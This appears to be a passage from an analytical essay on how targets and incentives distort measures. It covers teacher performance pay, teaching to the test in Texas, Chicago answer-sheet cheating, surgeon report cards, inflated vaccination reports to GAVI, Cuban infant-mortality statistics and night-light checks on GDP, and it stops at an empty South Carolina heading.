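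This looks mostly like a reporting gap, because the separate exam, which served as an audit measure, showed little or no extra learning. But the estimates are imprecise. The results on the two exams did not differ significantly, and the data are consistent with a real gain of about 0.1 on the separate one. Glewwe and colleagues also found no sign that anything they measured had got worse, as it would have if tested and untested skills had competed strongly.

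*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a larger trial in 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress. Teachers in another 100 shared a bonus for the whole school's progress, and the rest had no bonuses. The rate was 500 rupees (about $11) for each percentage point rise in average maths and language marks, after a threshold in the first year. The economists expected the average bonus to be about 3 percent of a year's salary. They also tested pupils in science and social studies, which earned teachers no bonus.

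| Subject | Did it earn a bonus? | Gain after two years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | 0.27 |
| Language | Yes | 0.17 |
| Social studies | No | 0.18 |
| Science | No | 0.11 |

The gains in maths and language don't seem to come from drilling. Pupils improved about as much on new questions as on ones from earlier tests, and they also improved on questions that put a familiar idea in an unfamiliar form. Outside examiners gave the tests and marked them the same day. Teachers were absent as often as before, but they taught more when they were there.

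Pupils in the bonus schools probably improved in science and social studies because they had learned to read better and could learn more in every lesson, not because those subjects got extra attention. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman took account of each pupil's progress in maths and language, pupils in the bonus schools did no better in the other two subjects than pupils elsewhere. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, tasks are complementary when doing one makes the other easier for the teacher. In India the benefit seems to have come through the pupils' own learning, so science improved even if nobody taught more of it.

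The results may have been good partly because many Indian teachers had time to spare. A national study had found that a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 1 unit of learning and an hour of exam coaching adds 0.2. A teacher who switches from 10 hours of good teaching to 20 hours of coaching cuts her pupils' learning from 10 units to 4. But if she had been doing only 3 hours of good teaching, the switch would raise their learning from 3 units to 4.

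Spare time can't explain the contrast with Kenya, because Kenyan teachers were absent nearly as often. The reward formulas are a more promising explanation. In Kenya, only the top schools won anything, and teachers could raise their chances a good deal by getting more pupils to sit the exam. Indian teachers earned more with each point of progress.

The Kenyan programme also rewarded whole schools, which gives each teacher less reason to make an effort. In India, bonuses for individual teachers raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years, and shared bonuses raised them by 0.15. Among children who spent all five years of primary school under the programme, the individual bonuses raised science scores by 0.52 standard deviations and social studies scores by 0.30, while the overall effect of the shared bonuses was no longer statistically significant. But the shared bonuses did raise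 scores over the first two years, so group rewards can't be the whole explanation either. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also cite trials in New York and Tennessee where bonuses had no effect on what pupils learned.

### Pupils near the pass mark

A reward formula also affects which pupils get a teacher's attention. The best-known example is No Child Left Behind, an American law signed in 2002. It made states test pupils every year and penalised schools where too few reached a level called "proficient".

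If a class's three pupils are on course to score 30, 58 and 90 on a test with a pass mark of 60, raising the second pupil's score by two points adds one pass to the school's total. Raising the first pupil's score by twenty points adds none, and neither does any help the teacher gives the third.

The economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach examined how teachers responded to the law's pass marks. They found that teachers concentrated on pupils close to the pass mark and relatively neglected those far above or below it. Because this attention came at the expense of other pupils, a rising pass rate could hide a loss for the weakest children in the class.

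Muralidharan and Sundararaman designed their bonus to avoid this problem by basing it on the average gain of all the pupils, so a point counted the same whichever pupil gained it. After two years, pupils at every starting level had gained at least 0.1 standard deviations on average. A pass mark is easy for parents to understand, but it seems to have caused avoidable neglect.

### Teaching to a sample

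Teachers can also narrow their teaching within a single subject. No exam can cover everything in reading or maths, so examiners pick a sample of questions and treat the score as an estimate of the wider skill. The estimate is good as long as pupils know the sampled topics about as well as the rest.

If a maths course has 100 topics and its test covers 20 of them, a pupil who has mastered 60 topics, spread evenly over the course, will get about 12 of the 20 questions right. Her score of 60 percent accurately reflects how much of the course she knows. But if the same 20 topics come up every year, her teacher may notice and teach her the eight she doesn't know. Her score would then rise to 100 percent, though she would have mastered only 68 topics. Only 8 points of the 40-point rise would reflect real learning, and if the coaching took time from other topics, she may know fewer than 68.

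Texas had a test of roughly this kind in the 1990s. The state published the questions after each exam, and each year's test closely resembled the last in content and format. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. It was also a high-stakes test: pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

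In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) checked Texas's reported test-score gains against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test. NAEP is a good audit measure because no pupil, teacher or school gains or loses by the result. It is also harder to coach for, because each pupil answers only some of the questions, which lets the whole test cover far more of the subject than one child could get through in a sitting.

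Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas (ages about nine or ten) rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color. Reading also improved across the country. White pupils in Texas gained 0.08 more than white pupils nationally, and pupils of color in Texas gained no more than their counterparts elsewhere.

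The gap between black and white pupils was shrinking quickly on the state test, but on NAEP it was about twice as large and growing slightly. An official who trusted the state test would have concluded that a serious problem was going away.

The maths results were more encouraging. NAEP scores in fourth-grade maths rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the rest of the country. The state test showed much larger gains, but some of the improvement was real.

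Klein and colleagues also gave three tests with no stakes to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Pupils who did well on the state maths test tended to do well on a separate maths test, with a correlation of 0.46. But the correlation between schools' average scores on the two tests was 0.02. School averages on the three tests without stakes were strongly correlated with one another, at 0.71 to 0.88.

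Coaching could produce this pattern. If some schools drill their pupils much harder than others, the drilling raises scores throughout those schools on the state test and changes how the schools rank. Within each school, the stronger pupils still do better on both tests. Twenty schools from one part of Texas are too few to be sure, and a true correlation of 0.4 would also fit the data.

Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared the Texas test and NAEP question by question. Among fourth graders, differences in the skills and question formats tested explained why scores had risen faster on the Texas test than on NAEP. This suggests that these children got better at the skills and formats the state had chosen to test. The same differences didn't explain the gap among eighth graders, so that gap may have had other causes, including cheating.

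### State tests and the national test since 2009

Texas attracted attention for its large gains, so it may not be typical. A newer paper, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), covers the whole country from 2009 to 2024. It compares how much each state's average fourth- and eighth-grade scores in maths and reading changed over two years on the state's own test and on NAEP. It excludes any period in which a state changed its test or pass marks. Its main results also exclude 2019 to 2022, when the pandemic made scores fall unusually fast.

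A direct comparison of these changes would make the two tests look less alike than they are, because both contain random error. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, so a state's average can move just because a different group of children took the test. These errors are unrelated to the errors in the state test. They increase the spread of each set of changes but don't make the two sets move together, which drags the correlation towards zero:

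observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, the share of the variation in measured changes that reflects real change. The reliability of a two-year change is only 0.45 for NAEP and between 0.49 and 0.61 for state tests.

The results for 2015 to 2024 imply an observed correlation of about 0.39. If the reliability is 0.45 for the national test and 0.61 for the state tests, the square root of their product is 0.52, and dividing 0.39 by 0.52 gives a true correlation of roughly 0.74. If the state tests' reliability is 0.49 instead, the true correlation is 0.83. States whose pupils improved more on the state test therefore tended to improve more on the national one, and the two tests agreed much more closely than in the 20 Texas schools.

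The correction depends heavily on the amount of error in the state tests, which states don't publish. The error comes from comparing one year's questions with the next year's, not from sampling, since nearly every pupil takes the test. States make the comparison using a set of questions that appear in both years, and if pupils happen to find those unusually easy, the whole state's average shifts.

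To estimate this error, reardon and colleagues compared how much scores in different grades had changed on each state's own test. They subtracted the differences between grades that were real according to NAEP, and treated the rest as error. The result was close to an earlier estimate from a single state. But if teachers coached one grade harder than another, this method would count the extra gain in that grade as random error, and the corrected correlation would be too high. Without correcting for random error, the correlation is 0.58 for 2015 to 2024 and 0.45 for the whole period since 2009.

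Correcting for noise doesn't remove the difference in average gains. State scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in each two-year period. The difference was larger in Texas, where for fourth-grade reading it works out to 0.09 per two years for white pupils and more for black and Hispanic pupils. Two earlier studies, one of them Jacob's, had found an average of 0.08. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since teachers are supposed to teach their own state's curriculum.

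A difference of 0.05 is small, but it reversed the trend. Between 2015 and 2024, again leaving out the pandemic period, NAEP scores fell by an average of 0.018 per two years, while state scores rose by 0.029. State tests showed fairly well which states were doing better than others, but they wrongly showed pupils in general improving.

### Did No Child Left Behind raise scores, and did easing it lower them?

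Since pressure can inflate state test scores, the best way to judge No Child Left Behind is by scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, used NAEP scores in a natural experiment. Some states had their own systems of rewards and penalties for schools before 2002, so the law changed less for them. Dee and Jacob compared the other states with this group to see whether their scores rose further above their earlier trend.

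By 2007, No Child Left Behind had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.23 standard deviations, with gains among both the lowest and the highest scorers. Teachers may have favoured pupils near the pass mark, but other pupils evidently didn't lose out everywhere. Eighth-grade maths scores also improved somewhat, especially among low-scoring groups. Dee and Jacob found no evidence of any gain in fourth-grade reading, although schools were under the same pressure to raise those scores.

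The maths result comes from NAEP, a test that nobody had a reason to coach for, so strong pressure on one measure did produce real learning here. We can't tell from the NAEP maths and reading scores whether pupils learned less history or music in exchange.

The pressure later eased. From 2012 the federal government exempted many states from parts of the law, and in 2015 Congress replaced it with a law that leaves most decisions about penalties to the states. NAEP scores rose until 2013. According to figures in reardon and colleagues, they then fell in every two-year period up to 2019, by 0.08 standard deviations in total. They fell another 0.14 between 2019 and 2022, and had not recovered by 2024.

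Whether the easing contributed to this fall is still disputed in 2026. The timing fits, since the decline began soon after the exemptions. Dee and Jacob's results also make a link plausible, because if pressure raised maths scores, removing it could lower them again.

But other things changed at the same time. Many states brought in new standards and new tests between 2013 and 2015, and children were getting smartphones. The results by subject also fit poorly with the simplest version of the argument. No Child Left Behind had raised maths scores but not reading scores, so maths would be expected to suffer more when the pressure eased. Yet reading did worse between 2015 and 2024, outside the pandemic period. It fell by about 0.04 standard deviations every two years in both fourth and eighth grade, while maths rose by 0.02 in fourth grade and fell by 0.01 in eighth. Those averages include two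 years of recovery from the pandemic, which may make the maths trend look better than it otherwise would.

If high stakes were the main cause of the gap between state tests and NAEP, the gap should have narrowed after 2015. It was 0.04 in 2015–17, 0.06 in 2017–19 and 0.05 in 2022–24, close to the average for the whole period. Either schools still felt much of the old pressure, or much of the gap has another cause. A better test would compare states that kept strong penalties with similar states that dropped them, as Dee and Jacob did for the years when the pressure was rising.

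## Changing the count instead of the condition

Coaching pupils for a test involves some teaching, but a school can also raise its average score without any. It can exclude weak pupils, as some Texas schools did by exempting them from the state test, or it can alter pupils' answers. Surgeons, health ministries and governments can improve their numbers in similar ways.

A false record creates a gap between the reported number and the actual condition, but doesn't by itself show that health or learning has become less correlated with other things people value. Harm can follow if someone acts on the false number, as when Chinese officials around 1960 took grain from hungry villages based on invented harvests. Harm can also come from how people produced the number, such as by turning patients away.

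### Heart surgeons and their patients

In December 1990 New York's health department began publishing the death rates of patients who had coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. At first it published figures only for hospitals, and in 1992 it added individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These "report cards" brought no bonuses or fines, but a surgeon's reputation and number of patients could depend on them.

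Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases wouldn't look incompetent. But a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that the database doesn't contain. Suppose she operates on 90 fairly healthy patients, of whom 2 percent die, and 10 very sick ones, of whom 20 percent die. Her surgical death rate is 3.8 percent. If she turns the sick patients away, it falls to 2 percent. But if 30 percent of them die without surgery, that is three deaths instead of two, and her published record still improves unless the adjustment fully captures how sick they were.

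Surgical records leave out patients who are turned away, so this is hard to detect. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, therefore followed nearly all elderly Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, who entered hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they later had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little choice about whom they admit. The economists compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states.

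After publication, bypass patients in the two states were about 4 to 5 percent less ill than the trend elsewhere predicted, measured by their hospital care in the previous year. Heart attack patients in general were no healthier. Surgeons did more bypasses, but all the extra operations went to people who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients got no more bypasses, and they got fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens an artery with a small balloon.

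The sicker patients did worse as a result. Their chance of returning to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, a large increase given that the rate among all heart attack patients was around 9 percent. They also had more repeat heart attacks. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other. Healthier patients benefited slightly, and hospital spending rose for both groups.

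When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had bypass surgery, they found that the share who died within a year had fallen by about one percentage point. Earlier studies of New York had used this kind of data to conclude that report cards had greatly improved care, but Dranove and colleagues attributed the fall to healthier patients.

The target harmed heart patients, whose health the death rates were supposed to protect, because surgeons changed whom they treated. This is strong evidence that a proxy can diverge from what it is meant to measure, but much weaker evidence that improving people's health makes them worse off in other ways.

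The report cards also had benefits. Sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites a later finding by Chen and Meinecke that public report cards led to both patient selection and better care. The economist Jonathan Kolstad reported in 2013 that Pennsylvania surgeons improved after learning how they compared with their colleagues, and that the comparison mattered more than the prospect of gaining or losing patients.

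Dranove and colleagues had data for at most the first four years, and thought benefits might take longer to appear. They also suggested that it would be better to report results for everyone with an illness, not just those who have a particular operation. A heart attack patient would then still be counted if a surgeon refused to operate.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's public school district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. The district could close a school that failed to improve and dismiss or move its staff. From 1997, pupils in certain grades also had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths to move up a grade. The test was multiple choice, and school staff collected the answer sheets and "cleaned" them of stray pencil marks before sending them off.

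Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers or administrators who had done more than clean. They had every answer that pupils in grades three to eight gave between 1993 and 2000, and they searched for two signs of cheating:

- **An unusual jump in scores.** If a class leaps ahead one year and then makes little progress the next, the pupils may never have learned the material.
- **Suspicious answers.** If fifteen weak pupils all give the same correct answers to the last five questions, which are usually the hardest, someone may have filled them in.

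Odd answers and a jump in scores can each occur by chance. Across most classrooms, those with odder answers were hardly more likely to show a jump, but the share with a jump rose steeply among the classes with the oddest answers. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess over the pattern in most classrooms as cheating and estimated that it occurred in about 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

That estimate is probably too low. When the researchers tested the method by changing six answers for half the pupils in a class, it caught the changes less than 60 percent of the time. It also couldn't detect subtler cheating, such as giving pupils extra time.

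In spring 2002 the school system let them check their suspicions. A few weeks after the official test, students in more than 100 classrooms took another one under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table gives average reading gains since the previous spring, in points on the test's scale.

| Classrooms | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large jump | 28.8 | 12.6 |
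| Suspicious answers but no large jump | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large jump but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The retest, an audit measure, separated cheating from good teaching very well and showed how much pupils had really learned. Pupils in the classes with suspicious answers and a large jump in scores had gained about as much as pupils in the randomly chosen classes, so their teachers seem to have added false points to an ordinary year of learning. Pupils in the other suspected group had learned much less, but cheating may not be the reason, because Jacob and Levitt had picked those classes on the suspicion that weak teachers were hiding poor results.

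Cheating increased after 1996 in low-achieving classrooms, where the new rules put schools and pupils at risk, but not in average or strong ones. Cheating was about 65 percent less common in classes that mixed two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of answers to cheat. Teachers responded to fairly weak pressure, since the city didn't close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years.

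The school system used the retests to begin disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff. Jacob and Levitt didn't track what happened to the pupils afterward, so their study is evidence of inflated scores but not of harm to them. A false pass could have sent a child into the next grade unprepared, or it could have spared a child from needlessly repeating a year.

### Payments for vaccinated children

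In 2000, GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child they vaccinated. A child counted as vaccinated after three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. GAVI took the numbers from the governments' own records.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official reports with household surveys, which ask families whether their children have had the vaccine. In the 51 countries that received payments, governments had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children by 2006. The estimate from the surveys was 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). GAVI had paid $290 million, when the survey figures would have justified about $150 million.

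The exaggeration varied widely between countries. According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), six countries overstated their progress fourfold, while eight reported fewer additional vaccinated children than surveys found. Niger and Mali reported that nearly every child had received the vaccine, but surveys found that around half had.

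Some of this was surely bad record-keeping. Statistics Norway examined the study and visited four countries, and *Towards universal childhood immunisation* (Roll-Hansen, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes health services with too few staff, high turnover and only a rough idea of how many children they were supposed to vaccinate. But Lim and colleagues found that the gap between records and surveys widened when GAVI's payments began, even after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Bad record-keeping alone wouldn't normally get worse at the same time as payments started.

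Roll-Hansen and colleagues judged the results robust but objected that the study combined two kinds of GAVI payment, up-front investments and rewards for results. Combining them makes the estimate of overpayment less reliable than the estimate of overreporting.

Surveys can also be wrong. *Survey measurement of vaccine acceptance and uptake in LMICs* (Collins, 2024) compared surveys with official records in 14 low- and middle-income countries and found that people typically reported much higher vaccination rates than the records showed. Roll-Hansen and colleagues add that surveys may miss the families that health workers also struggle to reach. Both errors would make survey estimates of coverage too high, so the real gap in the GAVI countries may have been even larger.

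A later estimate seems much smaller. The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* reports that GAVI's offer led 41 African countries to overstate vaccination coverage by 5 percent. But the two estimates measure different things, and a small error in the level of coverage can be a large error in the change. Suppose a country with a million infants a year raises coverage from 60 to 66 percent but overstates the new figure by 5 percent, reporting about 69 percent. It has vaccinated 60,000 additional children and claims payment for about 90,000.

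The same research found that governments could also be misled by false numbers. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, studied African countries that stopped charging school fees and gave schools a grant for each pupil. Before the change, official enrolment exceeded survey estimates by 2.4 percentage points. Afterwards the gap grew by roughly 10 points, as schools gained a reason to report pupils who weren't there.

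GAVI froze its reward payments within days of the study's publication, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008). By 2014 the scheme had ended, and McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, welcomed GAVI's new plans for checking data.

Millions more children did get the vaccine during those years, so health didn't decline while the numbers rose. But children wrongly recorded as protected were at risk, because a health ministry that believes it has reached nearly everyone has little reason to send out more nurses. Children could well have died as a result in places like Niger and Mali, but none of these studies measured whether any did.

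### Infant deaths in Cuba

Cuba's infant mortality rate has been disputed for longer. The rate includes deaths only among babies born alive, so a doctor who records a death an hour after birth as a stillbirth lowers the rate without saving anyone.

The Cuban state attaches great importance to its infant mortality rate. OnCuba News' *Why has infant mortality increased in Cuba* gives the official rate as 38.7 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1970 and 4.0 in 2017 and 2018. Earlier accusations of misreporting had relied mostly on personal accounts, including some that the anthropologist Katherine Hirschfeld collected in Cuba.

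Gonzalez and Gilleskie (2017), in *Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country's Health*, looked for evidence in the statistics. Deaths late in pregnancy and deaths in the first week of life have many of the same causes, so countries with more of one usually have more of the other. In 2004 European countries recorded between 1.04 and 3.03 late fetal deaths for every death in the first week. Cuba recorded 6.1. Its rate of first-week deaths was lower than Germany's, but its rate of late fetal deaths was about twice that of Latvia, which had the highest rate in the European data.

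To correct the figures, they assumed that Cuba had recorded the right total of late fetal and first-week deaths but divided it wrongly. If r is the true ratio of late fetal deaths to first-week deaths, then:

first-week deaths = total / (1 + r)

Cuba's total was about 15.1 per 1,000 births. The highest European ratio, 3.03, implies 3.7 first-week deaths per 1,000, and the lowest, 1.04, implies 7.4, while Cuba reported 2.1. Adding deaths later in the first year gives an infant mortality rate of roughly 7.4 to 11.1, compared with the official 5.8. Gonzalez and Gilleskie conclude that the true rate was probably close to twice the reported one.

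This evidence is indirect, because nobody compared the official entries with what had happened in the delivery rooms. Late abortions could inflate the count of fetal deaths, although according to Cuba's health yearbook, its figures follow international definitions, and as far as Gonzalez and Gilleskie know, those exclude late abortions. Doctors elsewhere also disagree about borderline cases. Woods, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Variation in classification of live birth with newborn period death*, found that hospitals in North Carolina classified very early deaths differently, even after adjusting for differences between mothers and babies. But honest disagreement is unlikely to explain why Cuba's ratio was twice as high as any in Europe. It was above 4 every year from 1996 to 2012.

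Abortion can also lower infant mortality without anyone falsifying records. More than 99 percent of pregnant women in Cuba have a scan of the baby's heart, according to *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries*, and many pregnancies end in abortion when doctors find a serious defect. If the parents choose freely, this is ordinary medical care, even though it changes which babies are counted in the statistics.

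Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018) argue in *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity* that women don't always freely choose to end risky pregnancies. They accuse the government of manipulating data and of getting good results through repression, including pressure from doctors to end such pregnancies. If this pressure is common, women have lost control over their own pregnancies so that a health statistic could improve, which is much more serious than a wrong entry in a register. It is unclear how common it is.

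Their critics reply in *The virtues of repression* that Cuba's health indicators are excellent by global standards even after the proposed corrections. Geloso, Berdine and Powell largely accept this in *Making sense of dictatorships and health outcomes*, and even write that the corrected figures surpass those of advanced economies. That claim is hard to reconcile with a corrected infant mortality rate of 7.4 to 11.1, when the European average was about 5. Gonzalez and Gilleskie's more modest conclusion, that Cuba did slightly better than countries at a similar level of development, fits the numbers better.

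Pressure to lower the infant mortality rate also led to real care. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Prenatal Health in Cuba* describes repeated ultrasounds, home visits from doctors, and maternity homes where women who aren't gaining enough weight can stay until they do. Cuban records also show some bad outcomes. *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba* (Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues, 2026) reports that infant mortality has risen from 4.0 to 9.9 per 1,000.

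### Economic growth and light at night

Governments have an interest in reporting fast economic growth, and in many countries nobody independent checks the figures. Satellite measurements of light at night offer one possible check. Statistics offices can't alter these measurements, and a country tends to give off more light as its income rises because people put up more street lamps, shops and houses.

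The economist Luis Martínez used this idea in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), comparing how much reported GDP rose for a given increase in light under different political systems. If a 10 percent increase in light went with 3 percent growth in democracies but 4 percent in autocracies, for example, the autocracies might be reporting growth that didn't happen. He found such a difference and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a country that really grew by 4 percent would report 5.4 percent.

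The gap might reflect differences in how growth shows up in satellite images. A country where the government builds steel mills may add more GDP for the same increase in night-time light than one where citizens open restaurants. The older satellites also recorded bright city centres poorly because their sensors couldn't register light above a maximum brightness. Martínez adjusted for many differences between countries, including the structure of their economies, and the gap remained. Differences in lighting alone can't easily explain why the gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate, and in the parts of GDP that depend most on official information.

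Still, an average across autocracies can't show that any particular one is lying. In *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (2017), Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin also used night lights and concluded that China's official growth figures for the preceding years were, if anything, too low.

False growth figures can also make it look as if income and health have stopped improving together when they haven't. A country that grows by 4 percent a year is 48 percent richer after ten years, but if it reports 5.4 percent a year, it will appear to be 69 percent richer. Even if its people's health improved exactly as much as the real increase in income would predict, researchers who trusted the official figures would conclude that health had fallen behind.

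## What test pressure did to pupils' later lives

An audit measure can show whether pupils learned more, but not whether the learning benefited them. Test scores matter largely because pupils who score higher tend to stay in education longer and earn more as adults. Test pressure could raise scores even on an audit measure while pupils' later lives stayed the same or got worse. Researchers have to wait about ten years to see what the pupils went on to do.

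### Rising thresholds in Texas

*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed 887,713 pupils who started high school in Texas between 1995 and 1999. The state rated each high school mainly on the share of pupils who passed the tenth-grade exams in reading, writing and maths. It calculated separate pass rates for white, black, Hispanic and poor pupils and rated the school on its lowest rate, which was nearly always in maths.

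A school needed a pass rate of at least 25 percent in 1995 to avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing". The state raised this threshold by five points a year, to 50 percent in 2000. A "Recognized" rating, the second highest, required 70 percent at first and 80 percent from 1998. Local newspapers printed the ratings, and the state could replace a Low-Performing school's staff or close the school, though it rarely did either.

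The rising thresholds created a natural experiment because pupils at the same school faced different pressure in different years. For example, a school that could expect 35 percent of its weakest group to pass was safely ten points above the threshold in 1995. By 1997 the threshold had reached 35 percent, and the school had about an even chance of getting the lowest rating.

Deming and colleagues made a prediction like this for every school, using pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores. They then compared a school's pupils from years when it was at risk with those from years when it was safe. They counted each pupil at their first high school, so a school couldn't improve its results by getting rid of weak pupils.

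The pressure most affected pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade. The table compares their results with those of similar pupils in safe years.

| Outcome | School at risk of the lowest rating | School close to a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | No clear change |
| Main maths courses passed, out of four | +0.07 | −0.11 |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
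| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Across Texas, about 5 percent of pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam went on to get a degree, and their earnings at 25 averaged about $14,000. A gain of 1.3 points in the degree rate is therefore substantial, while the earnings gain is about 2 percent and the earnings loss about 5 percent. The sizes depend on the method. When Deming and colleagues also used yearly changes in the mix of pupils entering each school, the gain in degrees fell to 0.6 points and the loss in degrees grew to 1.3 points, but the directions stayed the same.

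Pupils who had passed their eighth-grade exams did about as well in later life whether or not their school was under pressure. Pressure helped low-scoring pupils in struggling schools and hurt those in stronger schools. The average loss was larger than the average gain, but more of the low-scoring pupils attended struggling schools, and Deming estimates in *When Does Accountability Work?* that the effects roughly cancelled out overall.

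The struggling schools also give a rare chance to compare a gain made under pressure with the ordinary link between scores and earnings. Deming and colleagues cite an earlier finding that young people who scored 0.1 standard deviations higher on an American military entrance test earned about 2 percent more in their late twenties. Low-scoring pupils in the struggling schools gained 0.2 standard deviations in maths. At that rate, their earnings should have risen by about 4 percent, twice the actual increase. The tests and ages differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the link weakened under pressure and did not disappear.

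### The cheapest way to a better rating

Deming and colleagues think the two kinds of school reacted differently because each chose the easiest way to improve its rating. In these years, a school's rating didn't include the scores of pupils in special education, which is meant for children with disabilities. A school could therefore raise its pass rate either by teaching weak pupils or by classifying them as disabled.

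Removing pupils who would fail is less attractive when the threshold is low. If 35 of 100 pupils are on course to pass and the school needs 40 percent, it can teach five more to pass or remove 13 who would fail. If 75 are on course to pass and the school needs 80 percent, it can teach five more or remove seven. In general, a school that needs a pass rate of q must remove 1/q failing pupils for every pupil it would otherwise have to teach to the pass mark, which is 2.5 pupils at a threshold of 40 percent and 1.25 at 80 percent.

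School size made the difference larger. Schools at risk of the lowest rating averaged 212 pupils per year group, and only 56 percent of them had passed eighth-grade maths. Schools close to a high rating averaged 114, and 84 percent had passed. A small school could change its pass rate enough to matter by moving two or three children into special education, which nobody would find odd, while a large school would have had to move dozens.

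The records fit this explanation well. In schools close to a high rating, low-scoring pupils became 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education between eighth and tenth grade, which more than doubled the usual rate of 2 percent. The increase was larger where only a few pupils had failed an eighth-grade exam, which made them easier to single out. In struggling schools, the benefits were larger where year groups were bigger and more pupils had failed. If fear of punishment were the whole explanation, the number of weak pupils shouldn't have made much difference.

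Pupils in the struggling schools also passed more maths courses, such as precalculus, that went beyond the exam's roughly eighth-grade level. When Deming and colleagues controlled for these extra courses, the effects on degrees and earnings almost disappeared. This suggests that the courses led to the gains but doesn't prove it, since the pupils who chose more maths may also have been more ambitious.

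Pupils newly placed in special education could graduate without passing the exam. Low-scoring pupils in the stronger schools were, if anything, slightly more likely to get a high school diploma, but they learned less maths and did worse afterwards, so the graduation rate was as misleading as the school's rating.

But the reclassified pupils were too few to explain the whole loss. If the average fall of $748 a year in earnings had come only from the extra 2.4 percent who were reclassified, each would have lost about $31,000 a year, more than twice what a typical low-scoring pupil went on to earn. Each would also have had to miss more than four maths courses, but there were only four to take. Either these schools neglected many other weak pupils too, perhaps by steering them into easier classes, or the estimated losses are too large.

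In the struggling schools, pressure on scores improved both maths and the later outcomes that maths is supposed to help with. The stronger schools harmed their weakest pupils without raising those pupils' maths scores, so scores and later outcomes didn't really diverge there. The effect of a target probably depends on the easiest available way to meet it.

### What happened when Texas closed the loophole

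In 1999 Texas began counting special education pupils' scores in school ratings, partly under pressure from disability groups. Classifying a weak pupil as disabled no longer protected a school's rating by itself, but schools could still excuse special education pupils from the exam.

In *Included To Be Excluded*, the economist Gue Sung Choi compared schools that had many special education pupils before the change with schools that had few. For each additional 10 percentage points of these pupils in a school, the share of them who took the exam fell by about 7 points. Schools were most likely to excuse the weakest of these pupils. Choi roughly estimates that in an average school, those in the bottom quarter became 36 percent less likely to take the exam, and those in the top quarter only 2 percent less likely.

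Average scores among special education pupils rose sharply, as one would expect if the weakest had stopped taking the exam. When Choi followed the same children over time, their scores didn't improve. The state banned most exemptions in 2001 but at the same time introduced an alternative test that didn't count towards ratings, and schools gave that to their weakest pupils instead.

The pupils whom the reform was meant to help ended up worse off. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a high school's pupils in special education, their graduation rate fell by 0.7 points and their employment rate between ages 25 and 29 fell by 1.2 points. Test scores in the two kinds of school had started to diverge slightly before 1999, which weakens Choi's evidence somewhat. Still, the timing and the selection of the weakest pupils strongly support the idea that schools looked for the next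 easiest option once the first was no longer available.

### Pressure and later crime in South Carolina

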